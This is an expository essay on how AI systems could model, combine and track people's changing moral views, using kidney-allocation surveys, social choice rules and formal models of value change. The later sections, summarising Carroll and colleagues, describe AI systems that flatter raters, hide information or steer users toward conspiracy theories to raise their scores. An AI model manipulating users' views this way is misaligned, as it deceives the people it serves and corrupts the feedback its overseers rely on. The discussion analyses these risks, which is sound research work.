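The first answer helps in the middle row even though people are updating, because two noisy measurements are better than one. With more noise and slower change, the two weights move closer together. If people's underlying views had a correlation of 0.90 between interviews and noise reduced the measured correlation to 0.54, the weights would be 0.39 and 0.27, which looks much like settled dispositions. The comparison therefore tends to understate slow, genuine change.

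Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour in the General Social Survey, which interviewed Americans three times at two-year intervals between 2006 and 2014. The results were mixed but fitted settled dispositions better overall. Most changes were short-lived or due to measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, and it was more common for public behaviour and high-profile issues, including the moral issue of gay rights, than for private attitudes.

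An average over everyone can also hide a minority. If one person in ten permanently changes their moral views and the other nine only vary in their answers, the estimates will look like settled dispositions, and the test won't identify the people who changed. They may be the ones a designer most needs to ask again.

In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) argue that software that would advise users according to values they had entered beforehand wrongly assumes that those values are static. People's values shift gradually, and sometimes suddenly, as when they watched the video of George Floyd's murder, and a user might not notice in time to update her settings. The panel data suggest that lasting shifts are less common than this argument implies. But Liu and colleagues also argue that people's priorities vary with the situation, which could easily be true of someone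 with a settled disposition.

### Which models of revision fit

The evidence favours models in which people have fairly settled views that a conversation can shift temporarily. In Dietrich and List's theory of salient considerations, a persuader can change someone's preference by drawing attention to some considerations, and the old preference returns when they stop being salient. The decline in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up fits this theory, but it could also occur if people learned new facts, revised their beliefs and then forgot the facts. Researchers could test which explanation is right by reminding people of the considerations at the follow-up without repeating any facts. If salience was the cause, the reminder should bring back much of the effect.

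The idea that people's preferences stay fixed while their factual beliefs change still explains the results of the meat classes well, and perhaps those of the deliberative poll. It doesn't explain well why advice works without an argument, unless people treat the adviser as evidence about what is right. It also doesn't explain why a student in Royzman and colleagues' interviews gave up a general principle when she saw that it conflicted with her verdict. Coherence models predict that kind of revision, and they also predict the effect of a single counterexample in Horne and colleagues' experiments. But two students removing an inconsistency after an interviewer pointed it out is very little evidence that people look for inconsistencies on their own.

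The evidence supports Haidt's account of where moral change comes from better than his claim that reasons matter little. Most of the large shifts followed a conversation, whether in a classroom, at the deliberative poll or with an AI system. Few of these studies compared the conversation with reading the same arguments alone, so most can't show that the social part was necessary. Researchers could test this in the classes on eating meat by giving some students the article without the discussion.

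Experience is the hardest cause to assess. Experiments by Maier and colleagues showed that people come to rely more on a way of making decisions after it leads to good outcomes, but those outcomes were fictional. Experimenters cannot assign people to have a gay child or survive a plane crash. Researchers could use panel surveys to record such events and apply Kiley and Vaisey's test separately to the people who lived through them.

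In these persuasion experiments, the longest follow-up on moral judgments was two weeks, and the effect had grown by then. The effect on policy attitudes had mostly disappeared within months. Moral views may revert more slowly, or two weeks may be too short to see them revert. Researchers could test this in a kidney survey by giving half the participants a new argument about dependents, then asking everyone the same questions a day, a month and a year later.

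## What errors in individual models do to the combined result

A designer can defend using a crude model of each person by arguing that the models' errors should roughly cancel in a large group, since some will wrongly predict that a person favours patient A and others that a person favours patient B. If they do, a hospital could ignore many of the doubts about how people think.

Suppose 60 per cent of participants truly think that A ought to get a kidney and 40 per cent think that B should. Everyone answers wrongly 14 per cent of the time, which is about how often Boerstler and colleagues' participants departed from their usual answer on the most evenly divided pair. A's share of the answers is then

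0.60 × 0.86 + 0.40 × 0.14 = 0.572

The errors cut A's lead from 20 points to about 14, but A still wins. A larger group reduces the chance of an unlucky sample. With 25 randomly chosen participants, A would win about three-quarters of the time, and with 1,001 almost always.

Now suppose that only 45 per cent truly prefer A, and that they answer wrongly 5 per cent of the time, while the 55 per cent who prefer B answer wrongly 25 per cent of the time. A's share is

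0.45 × 0.95 + 0.55 × 0.25 = 0.565

Patient A wins with 56.5 per cent, although most people prefer patient B. Adding participants makes this wrong result more likely. A wins about three-quarters of the time with 25 participants and almost always with 1,001.

### When errors cancel

Write p for the share of people who truly prefer A, a for their error rate, and b for the error rate of those who prefer B. A wins if

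p(1 − 2a) > (1 − p)(1 − 2b)

Each error changes the margin by two, because it takes an answer away from one side and gives it to the other. If the two error rates are equal and below one half, the brackets cancel and the larger group always wins. The majority is therefore protected when people on both sides err about equally often. Randomness alone does not protect it, since every error in the 45–55 example could be a random slip.

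In a close contest, a small difference between the error rates for each side's supporters can change the winner. If 48 per cent of people prefer A and 52 per cent prefer B, and their models err 5 and 9 per cent of the time respectively, A gets the kidney. The most closely divided of Boerstler and colleagues' repeated pairs had about the same split.

In kidney surveys, individual models may be more accurate for some people than for others. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, people with unstable answers used more features and were harder to predict. Someone who cares about one thing may therefore answer more predictably than someone who weighs several. If these two groups tend to favour different patients, people who care about one thing will have too much influence on the combined result.

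Discarding inconsistent participants could make this worse. If a designer in the 45–55 example asked everyone twice and dropped those who contradicted themselves, A's share would rise to 59 per cent, because most of the people dropped would be B's supporters. Asking more often and counting each person's most frequent answer works better, provided that a person's slips are independent of each other. With five repetitions A would still win narrowly, but with seven B would win with 51 per cent.

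Repetition can't help if the model has the wrong form. A weighted sum can fit every survey answer of someone who always puts patients with dependents first, yet pick the patient without dependents in a later case where that patient would live unusually longer than the other. If 55 per cent of participants followed that rule and the rest preferred the longer life, all the models' votes would go to the patient that most participants would reject.

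Designers can rarely check whether the errors in individual models have cancelled out. Noothigattu and colleagues could compare their system's choices with the right answers for artificial voters, but not for Moral Machine, because nobody knows what its 1.3 million visitors would have chosen as a group.

### Questions chosen from earlier answers

Long surveys are expensive and tiring, so some researchers use *active learning*, in which a program chooses each question based on the answers so far. This reduces the number of questions needed if the program's assumptions about the person are right.

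Suppose a program estimates how many years of life one dependent is worth to a participant, on the assumption that the answer lies between 0 and 16. It starts at the midpoint, with a choice between eight extra years for one patient and one dependent for the other. She picks the years, and picks them again when the number drops to four, so the range narrows to 0 to 4. Then she thinks about what children lose when a parent dies, and decides that a dependent is worth 12 years. The next two questions offer two years and then three, and she picks the dependent both times. The program narrows the range to between three and four years and keeps choosing questions from it. If it had chosen questions at random between 0 and 16, half of the later ones would have fallen between 4 and 12 years, where her answers would contradict the range of 0 to 4.

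Practical methods allow for errors, so they can recover from such a change, but recovering takes extra questions. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) uses simulations to test how much this matters, comparing random questions with two active methods. One chooses the pair whose scores are closest in the current model. The other, a Bayesian method, considers many models that could explain the answers so far and chooses a question for which those models give confident but conflicting predictions.

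Each set-up had 50 simulated people. The number of features ranged from 3 to 15 and the number of questions from 5 to 50. The program fitted a weighted sum to each person's answers, then predicted her choices in 1,000 new comparisons. When people used fixed weights and made no errors, both active methods beat random questions. The table gives the results when an assumption failed.

| What the simulated person did | Active learning compared with random questions |
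|---|---|
| Changed her weights early, with 5 features | The Bayesian method fell back, then usually moved ahead within 10 to 20 questions |
| Changed her weights after 20 or 30 questions, with 10 features | Often no better, and sometimes worse |
| Followed if-then rules | No better or worse with few features; the Bayesian method was slightly better with many |
| Let some features change the weight of others | Better only if there were few such interactions |
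| Used features missing from the survey | The advantage shrank as more features were missing |
| Used fixed weights but made random errors | The Bayesian method was better even with a lot of noise |
| Drew slightly different weights for each answer | About the same at almost every level of noise |

The changes included dropping every feature except the most important one, starting to use all the features, and adopting completely new weights. Smaller changes did less damage. For example, both active methods recovered well when people kept only their four most important features.

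The last two rows of the table correspond to a single ranking with errors and a mixture of rankings, respectively. Regenwetter and colleagues' data on moral principles favoured the mixture. If kidney judgments work the same way, active learning may offer little advantage over asking random questions.

Another drawback of asking about the closest pairs is that people's answers are least stable when two patients are close. The Bayesian method partly avoids this by skipping questions that all the plausible models treat as close, which may be why it handled random errors better.

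Keswani and colleagues measured accuracy for each person separately and did not combine people's preferences. But a program that assumes a weighted sum will usually be more accurate for people who weigh and add factors than for people who follow if-then rules. If those groups favour different patients, the errors in their models won't cancel when the models are combined. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving recent answers more weight or allowing for several kinds of model, though to do this well, a designer has to know what to expect. An easy precaution would be to pick some of the questions at random and check whether the model predicts the answers to those as well as it predicts the rest.

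### Trusting some models more than others

A designer who knows that some models are unreliable might give them less weight. But if she adjusts the weights separately for each option, the system can choose an option even when every model ranks the same alternative higher. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, prove this for ethical theories, which they weight by how many people support each one.

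In their example, a firefighting robot is in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either a store of scarce insulin or an unconscious patient. One theory ranks acts by their calculated consequences. The other ranks them by moral rules where it has them and by calculated consequences where it doesn't. Both rank saving the insulin higher. Sixty per cent of people support the first theory and 40 per cent the second.

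The robot's small computer makes poor forecasts, so any score that relies on a forecast keeps only a tenth of its weight. Only the second theory's score for the patient doesn't rely on one, because it comes from a rule to save lives wherever possible. For the patient, the first theory's weight therefore falls from 0.60 to 0.06, while the second's stays at 0.40. Rescaled to add up to 1, these weights become 0.13 and 0.87. For the insulin, both weights fall to a tenth, so rescaling restores them to 0.60 and 0.40.

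| | Insulin: score | Insulin: weight | Patient: score | Patient: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates consequences | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Follows rules where it can | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted total | 2.20 | | 2.61 | |

The robot saves the patient, which violates the *weak Pareto principle*. This principle requires the combined ranking to put one option above another whenever every individual ranking does. Szabo and Modgil compare the result to *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. In their example, each department at Berkeley admitted women at a higher rate, but the university overall admitted men at a higher rate because women applied more often to selective departments. The second theory is like an easy department because it gives high scores to everything, and it makes up a far larger share of the patient's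 total score than of the insulin's.

Szabo and Modgil do not regard this as a defect, because they think a rule for combining judgments should respond to how reliable each judgment is in the circumstances. That aim is sensible, but the robot's choice also depends on where each theory's scale begins. Subtracting 3 from both of the second theory's scores changes neither its ranking nor the gap between the scores, but the insulin then wins by 1 to 0.

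Bradley-Terry scores have the same weakness, since only the differences between them are meaningful. If a hospital changed the weight of each participant's model from one patient to the next, it could turn down a patient whom every model favoured, only because of where the program arbitrarily set the zero point of one participant's scale. It can avoid this by giving each model the same weight for both patients in a comparison.

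### A minority with perfectly accurate models

Even if every model described its person perfectly, people would still disagree, and a designer would have to decide how much influence each group should have. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, isolate this problem by assuming that the system knows everyone's weights exactly and averages them, as Noothigattu and colleagues proposed for driverless cars. They also assume that the population consists of a majority and a minority, and that everyone within a group has the same weights.

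Suppose 70 per cent of people care only about years of life and 30 per cent care only about dependents, with both features on comparable scales. The average weights are 0.7 and 0.3. The groups disagree when one patient would gain more years and the other has more dependents. The averaged weights favour the minority's choice only if the gap in dependents is more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times the gap in years. If all proportions between the two gaps are equally likely, in the sense that Feffer and colleagues assume, this happens in about 26 per cent of the disputed cases, a little less than the minority's share of the population.

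The shortfall grows as the groups' views move further apart. We can picture each group's weights as an arrow pointing toward what the group cares about. Groups that care about unrelated things, as in the example, have arrows 90 degrees apart, and groups that disagree about every case have arrows 180 degrees apart. The minority's share of disputed cases is the angle between the average arrow and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows.

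| Size of minority | Cases won, arrows 30° apart | 90° apart | 150° apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.7% | 7.0% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 29.6% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 39.8% | 37.4% | 25.5% |

"Tyranny" seems too strong a word for these figures. A majority vote among the same models would give the minority none of the disputed cases. The cases the minority wins under averaging are those where its scores differ a lot and the majority's differ little, which some people would consider a fair compromise. A group's share of wins doesn't measure how much the group cares about each case.

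The case for "tyranny" is stronger when people misreport their views. In the example, the majority could claim a weight of 0.90 on years and −0.43 on dependents, as if having children should count against a patient. Since 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1 is about zero, dependents drop out of the average and the majority decides every case. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the groups reach a stable outcome, in which neither could gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. Members of a group needn't coordinate, but they have to know the size of each group and the direction of the average. In a kidney survey, they would also have to answer dozens of comparisons as if they held the false weights. Organised groups that know the formula might manage this, but ordinary participants probably wouldn't.

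Feffer and colleagues discuss two alternatives. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie in their two-group model, but the majority then always wins. Picking one participant at random and using her weights also removes the incentive and gives the minority a 30 per cent chance of deciding. But it ignores everyone else's weights, and economists have objected that it leaves too much to chance.

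### What a better account of people could settle

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that designers should use *social choice theory* to decide whose views to collect, in what form, and how to combine them. This field studies methods of combining people's preferences. They expect this approach to make systems fairer and more widely accepted, and they cite research suggesting that voting can produce more accurate answers to questions of fact.

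An example from their paper shows how much depends on the voting rule. Suppose 23 people rank three patients:

| Number of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda rule gives two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, who has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. In head-to-head votes, A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. A rule called ranked pairs resolves this cycle by dropping the narrowest result, A's win over B, which makes B the winner. The hospital could not work out which rule to use by describing the 23 people more accurately.

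Conitzer and colleagues also warn that some standard ways of training chatbots implicitly use the Borda rule, which near-duplicate answers can distort. The rule gives an answer one point each time a rater ranks it above another answer. Suppose three raters prefer answer A to answer B and two prefer B to A, so A wins. The developers then add a slightly worse copy of B, which every rater ranks directly below B. B now wins by seven points to six, although no rater has changed their mind about A and B.

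Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, explicitly disagree with Conitzer and colleagues about what such methods can achieve. They argue that combining people's preferences "merely relocates" moral theory, often to places where nobody will notice it. Designers make a moral choice when they decide who has a say, how to measure preferences and which rule to use.

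They also distinguish between scoring options and deciding which ones are permissible. In their example, a content-moderation system decides whether to remove a famous photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack. Leaving it up scores 4 moral points and removing it scores 3. If any positive score makes an option permissible, both are. A stricter standard might permit only leaving it up, and the scores don't determine which standard is right.

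Baum and Slavkovik are right that choosing the participants, questions and voting rule involves moral choices, but Conitzer and colleagues do not really deny it. They treat those choices as open, and even ask whether designers should count everyone equally. Social choice theory is useful because it can be used to prove how each rule behaves, such as whether near-duplicate options can change the winner, but someone still has to decide whether that property matters more than another that the rule lacks.

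A description of people can also hide a moral choice. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether designers should correct for quirks in how people answer. Doing so assumes that people have "true" values behind their answers, and might remove valuable information or give someone an excuse to discard inconvenient views. The argument that errors cancel makes the same assumption, which may be false if people form their views only while answering. If a participant counts one child the same as two, a designer who considers this a shortcut will treat some of her answers as errors, but a designer who accepts her reason will not.

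Better models of people would still improve the combined result. They could reduce errors that fall mostly in one direction, reveal concerns about the overall allocation that don't show up in single comparisons, and keep designers from mistaking a ranking created by pooling for one that individuals hold. They could also show whether people prefer the largest total benefit or the largest product of everyone's gains, although the hospital would still have to decide whether to follow that preference.

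A hospital could decide whether to improve its models of individual people or its voting rule by rerunning its system on the same past cases, first changing only the models and then only the voting rule. If changing the voting rule altered many more decisions, the hospital should spend time working out which rule is fair before paying for another survey.

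## Which of a person's views should count when they change

A hospital that surveys people once and uses the results for years will eventually apply views that some participants have given up. Suppose a participant said in January that heavy drinking should count against a patient. Over the summer her brother stops drinking after many failed attempts, and by December she thinks it should not count at all. The hospital now has two conflicting answers, much as it would if two participants disagreed. Much of the change in people's answers from week to week seems to be noise, which the hospital could handle by averaging, but this participant has changed her mind and can explain why.

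### Earlier views, later views and averages

A person would defend her latest view today, and she has seen more of life since she held the earlier one. These are good reasons to count the latest view, but people can also change their views for bad reasons. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food. In one version, the assistant has learned during training that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up truly satisfied with habits that would have horrified her at the start.

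An earlier view has the advantage that nobody can tamper with it afterwards, and people sometimes want it to bind them. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives the example of Fernando, whose pension scheme lets him commit irrevocably to sending 10 per cent of his pension to effective charities once he retires. He would like to opt in, but expects that by then he will prefer to give the money to his children. Going by the earliest view protects pledges like this one, but it protects bad views too. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user, Charlie, while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may go on encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

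Averaging a person's views over time stops any single moment from deciding everything, but it treats a view they have rejected like any other. If a man held racist views for 20 years and has opposed them for two, an average by years would still give the racist views 91 per cent of the weight. Pettigrew describes a less troubling case, Blandine, who wanted for years to play in a band but has now completely lost interest. She gets two offers on the same day, one to join a band and one to study physics. Her years of wanting to be a musician seem a poor reason to turn down the physics offer.

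### Pettigrew's weighted selves

Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves as a group whose values need combining. Pettigrew proposes that she use her current beliefs about what will happen, together with a weighted average of the utilities of all her selves. With two periods, the value of an option x is

U(x) = w₁ × u₁(x) + w₂ × u₂(x)

where u₁ and u₂ are the utilities of her earlier and later selves, and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. Here is Fernando's decision with invented utilities:

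| | Working Fernando | Retired Fernando | Equal weights | Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opts in | 10 | 2 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Stays out | 4 | 9 | 6.5 | 6.0 |

He should opt in if his working self has a weight above about 0.54. If he thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that his values will change, the expected rating in retirement is 6 for opting in and 6.5 for staying out. With equal weights, opting in then scores 8 overall and staying out scores 5.25.

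The arithmetic doesn't determine how much weight each self should get. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a post on the book's argument, appeals to something like a moral duty to one's other selves. Future selves deserve some weight because the decision affects them, and past selves may deserve some because their sacrifices put the present self where she is.

Averaging the utilities of different selves raises the same problem of scale as averaging different people's scores. If we double the retired Fernando's numbers, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, he should stay out, by 9.6 to 7.6.

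When a choice affects which values someone will have, the zero point of the scale used to score their options can change which option scores highest. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Aneri, can become a conservation officer, which suits her current values, or a police officer, which would probably teach her to value conformity more. Suppose she rates conservation work at 7 now and would still rate it at 7 after choosing it. She rates police work at 4 now, but would rate it at 7.5 as a police officer. If her current and future scores get equal weight, conservation work averages 7 and police work 5.75. Adding 4 to every score she would give as a police officer changes none of that future self's preferences, but it raises the average for police work to 7.75, above conservation work's 7.

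In Pettigrew's proposal, the combined numbers form a utility function, so a person can still rank all her options consistently and choose the best one, as the rational-choice model assumes. But she has several rankings rather than one fixed ranking for a designer to discover, and deciding how much each one counts requires moral argument.

Even the combined ranking may not last. Suppose Fernando always gives a weight of 0.6 to his present self and 0.4 to his other self. He would pay to opt in while working and, if the scheme allowed it, pay to get out once retired. Economists often call preferences irrational if they can be exploited this way, but Pettigrew argues that being exploitable does not make someone irrational. If he is right, one of the standard arguments for expecting consistency over time fails.

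To use this method, a hospital would need to know what its participants will think in ten years. A survey can't measure future views, so the hospital would need a model of how participants revise their views.

### What people would think on reflection, or with better information

A designer could also ask participants to think longer before answering. The considered view has a good claim to count, because the participant reaches it herself and it should depend less on passing moods. But people reflect using the principles they already have. Huckleberry Finn, for example, concludes on reflection that helping Jim escape slavery is wrong, because everyone has taught him that it is stealing. Most readers think his unreflective loyalty to Jim is better than his considered judgment.

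*Idealization* goes further and uses the views a person would hold if she were better placed to judge. In their 2024 book *Moral AI*, Jana Schaich Borg, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Vincent Conitzer propose correcting people's stated preferences for ignorance, confusion and bias. People often want this for themselves. A participant who turned down a patient because she misread 15 years as 5 would be glad if the hospital corrected the mistake.

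Some corrections are simple, such as leaving patients' race out of the survey, but others require a prediction. Suppose a participant gives each year of life gained a weight of 0.08 and each dependent 0.5. She must choose between a 65-year-old with one dependent and a 40-year-old with none who would gain 10 years. She believes the older patient would gain 3 years, so she scores the two at 0.74 and 0.80 and picks the younger. In fact, the older patient would gain 8 years. If she revises only her factual beliefs, the older patient's score rises to 1.14 and she switches.

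Under a coherence model, she may have believed the low figure partly because she already thought younger patients should come first. Once corrected, she might keep her verdict and give more weight to something else. Haidt's model also suggests that she would keep her verdict and find another reason for it. The "informed" preference therefore depends on which model of revision the designer uses. Researchers could test these models by giving half the participants the correct figure and comparing their answers with each model's prediction.

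Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, proposed a far more ambitious idealization in 2004, called *coherent extrapolated volition*. An AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and act on the wishes that agreed. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) describes the system as extrapolating the values people would hold if they were as smart as it is. The system could defer to an actual vote, but only "when people are grown enough to handle it".

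This proposal needs a model of revision even more than *Moral AI* does, because it predicts a long series of changes instead of one correction. Extrapolation could move people's views further apart if, as in the formal model of reflective equilibrium, some people care more about simplicity than others. If people revise their values by averaging the values of people they care about, a closely connected society will tend to converge, but the result will depend on everyone's starting values. Such agreement would be weak evidence that the shared view was wiser.

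Better information might also make someone's judgment worse. A committee member who vividly understood every patient's suffering might stop caring about any of them, as exhausted doctors sometimes do. A hospital would also have to explain to participants why it was following views none of them actually hold.

### Systems that change the views they follow

A system that talks to people, or chooses what they see, can influence the views it is meant to follow. Carroll and colleagues analyse this with a version of the *Markov decision process*, a standard mathematical description of a system that acts step by step to collect rewards. Normally, a fixed function determines the reward for each action. In their version, the function depends on the person's cognitive state, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change that state.

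In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone turns him back. Ordinary Bob scores each showing −100, while Bob the conspiracy theorist scores it +100. If leaving ordinary Bob alone scores 0, three showings in a row compare with leaving him alone as follows.

| View used to score each step | Three showings | Leaving him alone |
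|---|---|---|
| Bob's view at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob's view at each moment | +100 | 0 |
| Bob's view at the end | +300 | 0 |

A system that judges each step by Bob's view at the time will accept one bad step for the sake of the later ones. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise long-run engagement implicitly work this way. They compare the usual training of chatbots to the last row, because raters judge an answer after reading it. A chatbot can therefore gain by flattering raters or hiding information from them. Limiting a system to planning one step ahead doesn't reliably help, because clickbait, for instance, attracts clicks immediately and loses the user's trust only later.

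Using Bob's initial views could lock him into them, even though it looks safer. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories and draw him back if he loses interest. Asking him again later may not help, because by then he will say he wants more of them.

An assistant that follows someone's initial view can even turn them against it. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that follows his ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes. Carroll and colleagues put two ways of idealizing a person's views, coherent extrapolated volition and the correction of biases, in one category, in which the designer picks a single privileged view. They note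 that following this view could also lead the person away from it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. One uses the views a person would have developed if the system had done nothing, which allows for natural growth but no improvement beyond it. The most cautious, *ParetoUD*, permits a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every view the person could come to hold. Bob's two views conflict on conspiracy theories, so the system leaves him alone. Carroll and colleagues conclude that every objective either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use.

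The examples are deliberately simple, and they assume that the system knows exactly how a person's views will change. But learning more about people would not remove the main difficulty. If we replaced the conspiracy theories with conversations that lead a man to give up racist views, and kept all the numbers the same, many people would want the system to go ahead. Carroll and colleagues also argue that the mathematics may not be enough to identify the right objective.

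### Approval afterwards and limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence people's preferences and try to set limits on how. One limit is *reflective endorsement*. Writing τ for everything that happened and θ_T for the person's preferences at the end, it requires

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where D measures how dissatisfied she is when she looks back and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate. This would rule out influence that people come to regret. But Bob the conspiracy theorist regrets nothing, so he would pass.

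Other constraints have to rule out his case. Under *epistemic integrity*, a system must not, on average, increase the factual errors that shape someone's preferences, which would normally rule out conspiracy theories. Kanwal and Tran deliberately exclude moral disagreement from this test. They also want a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values to stay reasonably compatible, and a system that is unsure of that person's preferences to keep the person's options open.

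*Bounded influence* compares a person's expected preferences with those she would have under a baseline, such as having no AI system or learning from a human tutor. It limits the gap at every step, and also the sum of the gaps over time. The limit at each step applies to her distance from the baseline, though Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on speed. Suppose a participant's weight on dependents would otherwise stay at 0.5, and the limit is 0.1. A chatbot could move the weight to 0.6 in one conversation but never to 0.7, even over ten years. The formula also compares averages, so a chatbot equally likely to raise or lower her weight by 0.3 would count as having no influence.

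Limiting the size of a change doesn't distinguish corruption from improvement either. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparing people with how they would be without intervention works badly for those already on a harmful path, such as discrimination or addiction. They present their framework as a sketch, report no experiments, and leave the choice of baseline and tolerances open.

### Simulated users and changing norms

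*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates what might happen if everyone had a personal assistant that followed a slightly outdated model of their values. The simulation has 1,000 users, each represented by a list of 60 numbers, and each user's assistant keeps its own estimate of that list. Another list, called the environment, represents the values that work best in current conditions. This list drifts slowly and sometimes jumps. The simulation involves no real people or language models.

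Writing V for a user's values, M for the assistant's model of them and E for the environment, the main equations are

new M = M + λ(V − M)

new V = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V) + influence of neighbours + noise

The assistant updates its model at rate λ, the user adapts to the environment at rate w, and the assistant pulls the user towards its model with strength α. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but in these equations it measures the assistant's influence on the user.

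If the environment moves at a constant speed v, a single user ends up trailing it by

v × (1 + α/λ) / w

The table applies the model's default of w = 0.05 to one user with no neighbours or noise. The last column, which follows from the same equations, shows how long the user takes to close half the gap after a sudden jump.

| Assistant's influence (α) | Assistant's learning rate (λ) | Lag behind steady drift | Time to close half the gap |
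|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 steps | 14 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 steps | 25 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 steps | 80 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 steps | 27 steps |

An influential assistant with an outdated model therefore slows its user down a lot, while one that learns faster does much less damage. Simulations of the whole population show the same pattern. Tomašev and colleagues also describe a *trust trap*, in which simulated users rely on an assistant as long as it agrees with them, even when both have fallen far behind. If institutions follow the population's values, the environment itself changes more slowly.

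They call the main danger *value lock-in*. In one run, strongly influenced users still seemed trapped 120 steps after a large jump. But in the single-user equations, the gap always closes eventually if the environment stops changing. With the default settings, 37 per cent of the gap would remain after 120 steps, and it would keep shrinking. "Lock-in" here mostly means a long delay, although the delay never ends if the environment keeps changing.

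These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The assistant can only pull users towards their past values, and the environment always moves in the right direction, so more influence necessarily makes users worse off. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that real norms can change for the worse, as when a society erodes human rights protections. Attachment to older values might then be a safeguard.

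The proposed remedy is an assistant that reduces its influence and learns faster when its user has fallen behind. This works well in the simulation because the assistant can measure the distance to the best values. A real assistant would need a substitute for that measurement, and whoever chose the substitute would have to decide which changes in society's values are worth following.

### Tests for legitimate change

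These proposals suggest several tests of whether a change of view is legitimate. The table applies them to three people whose views change after they talk to a chatbot and would not have changed otherwise. Bob comes to believe conspiracy theories. A man gives up his racist views after hearing accurate accounts of his neighbours' lives. A woman stops caring about strangers abroad because the chatbot flatters her, though it tells her nothing false.

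| Test | Bob | The man | The woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person endorses the change afterwards | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The person would have approved it beforehand | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| It would have happened without the system | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Every view the person could hold prefers it to inaction | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| It adds no factual errors | Fails | Passes | Passes |
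| It fits a moral theory that counts everyone equally | Fails | Passes | Fails |

The first four tests give the same result for all three people, because they depend on who approves of the change or on what would have happened anyway. The test for factual errors flags Bob's case but not the woman's. A further test might forbid flattery and pressure whatever the result, but someone would still have to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. The moral theory gives the verdicts that most people would probably want, but a designer who relies on it no longer defers to people's own views.

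Approval beforehand is more useful when someone wants to change. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. Giang expects that spending time with his friend Gail will make him more like her. An assistant that encouraged him to see Gail would influence his values in a direction he had chosen. Carroll and colleagues note that their formal model cannot explicitly represent such preferences about one's own preferences.

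The problem is worse when a system combines many people's views, because anyone who wants to control the system then has a reason to change what people value. Baum defines manipulation broadly enough to include teaching ethics, spreading propaganda and killing everyone who holds a rival view. He suggests that a manipulation could be called bad if it goes against a society's existing collective process, such as its laws, or if it makes the system worse at deciding whose values count, measuring those values or combining them. It could also be called bad if it is wrong under an independent moral theory.

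These grounds can lead to different conclusions. If a system counts only living adults, killing opponents doesn't necessarily violate the second ground, since the system no longer counts the dead. The first wouldn't apply in a country whose laws don't come from collective choice, and only an independent moral theory could then provide a basis for condemning the killing. Baum argues that designers can't settle the standard by combining everyone's values, because the standard affects what those combined values will be.

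A hospital can avoid the hardest cases by not letting the system that uses people's answers try to persuade them. It can also ask participants why they changed an answer. The hospital should use the December answer from the woman whose brother stopped drinking, because a real event changed her mind, the system did not influence her, and she still stands by her new view.
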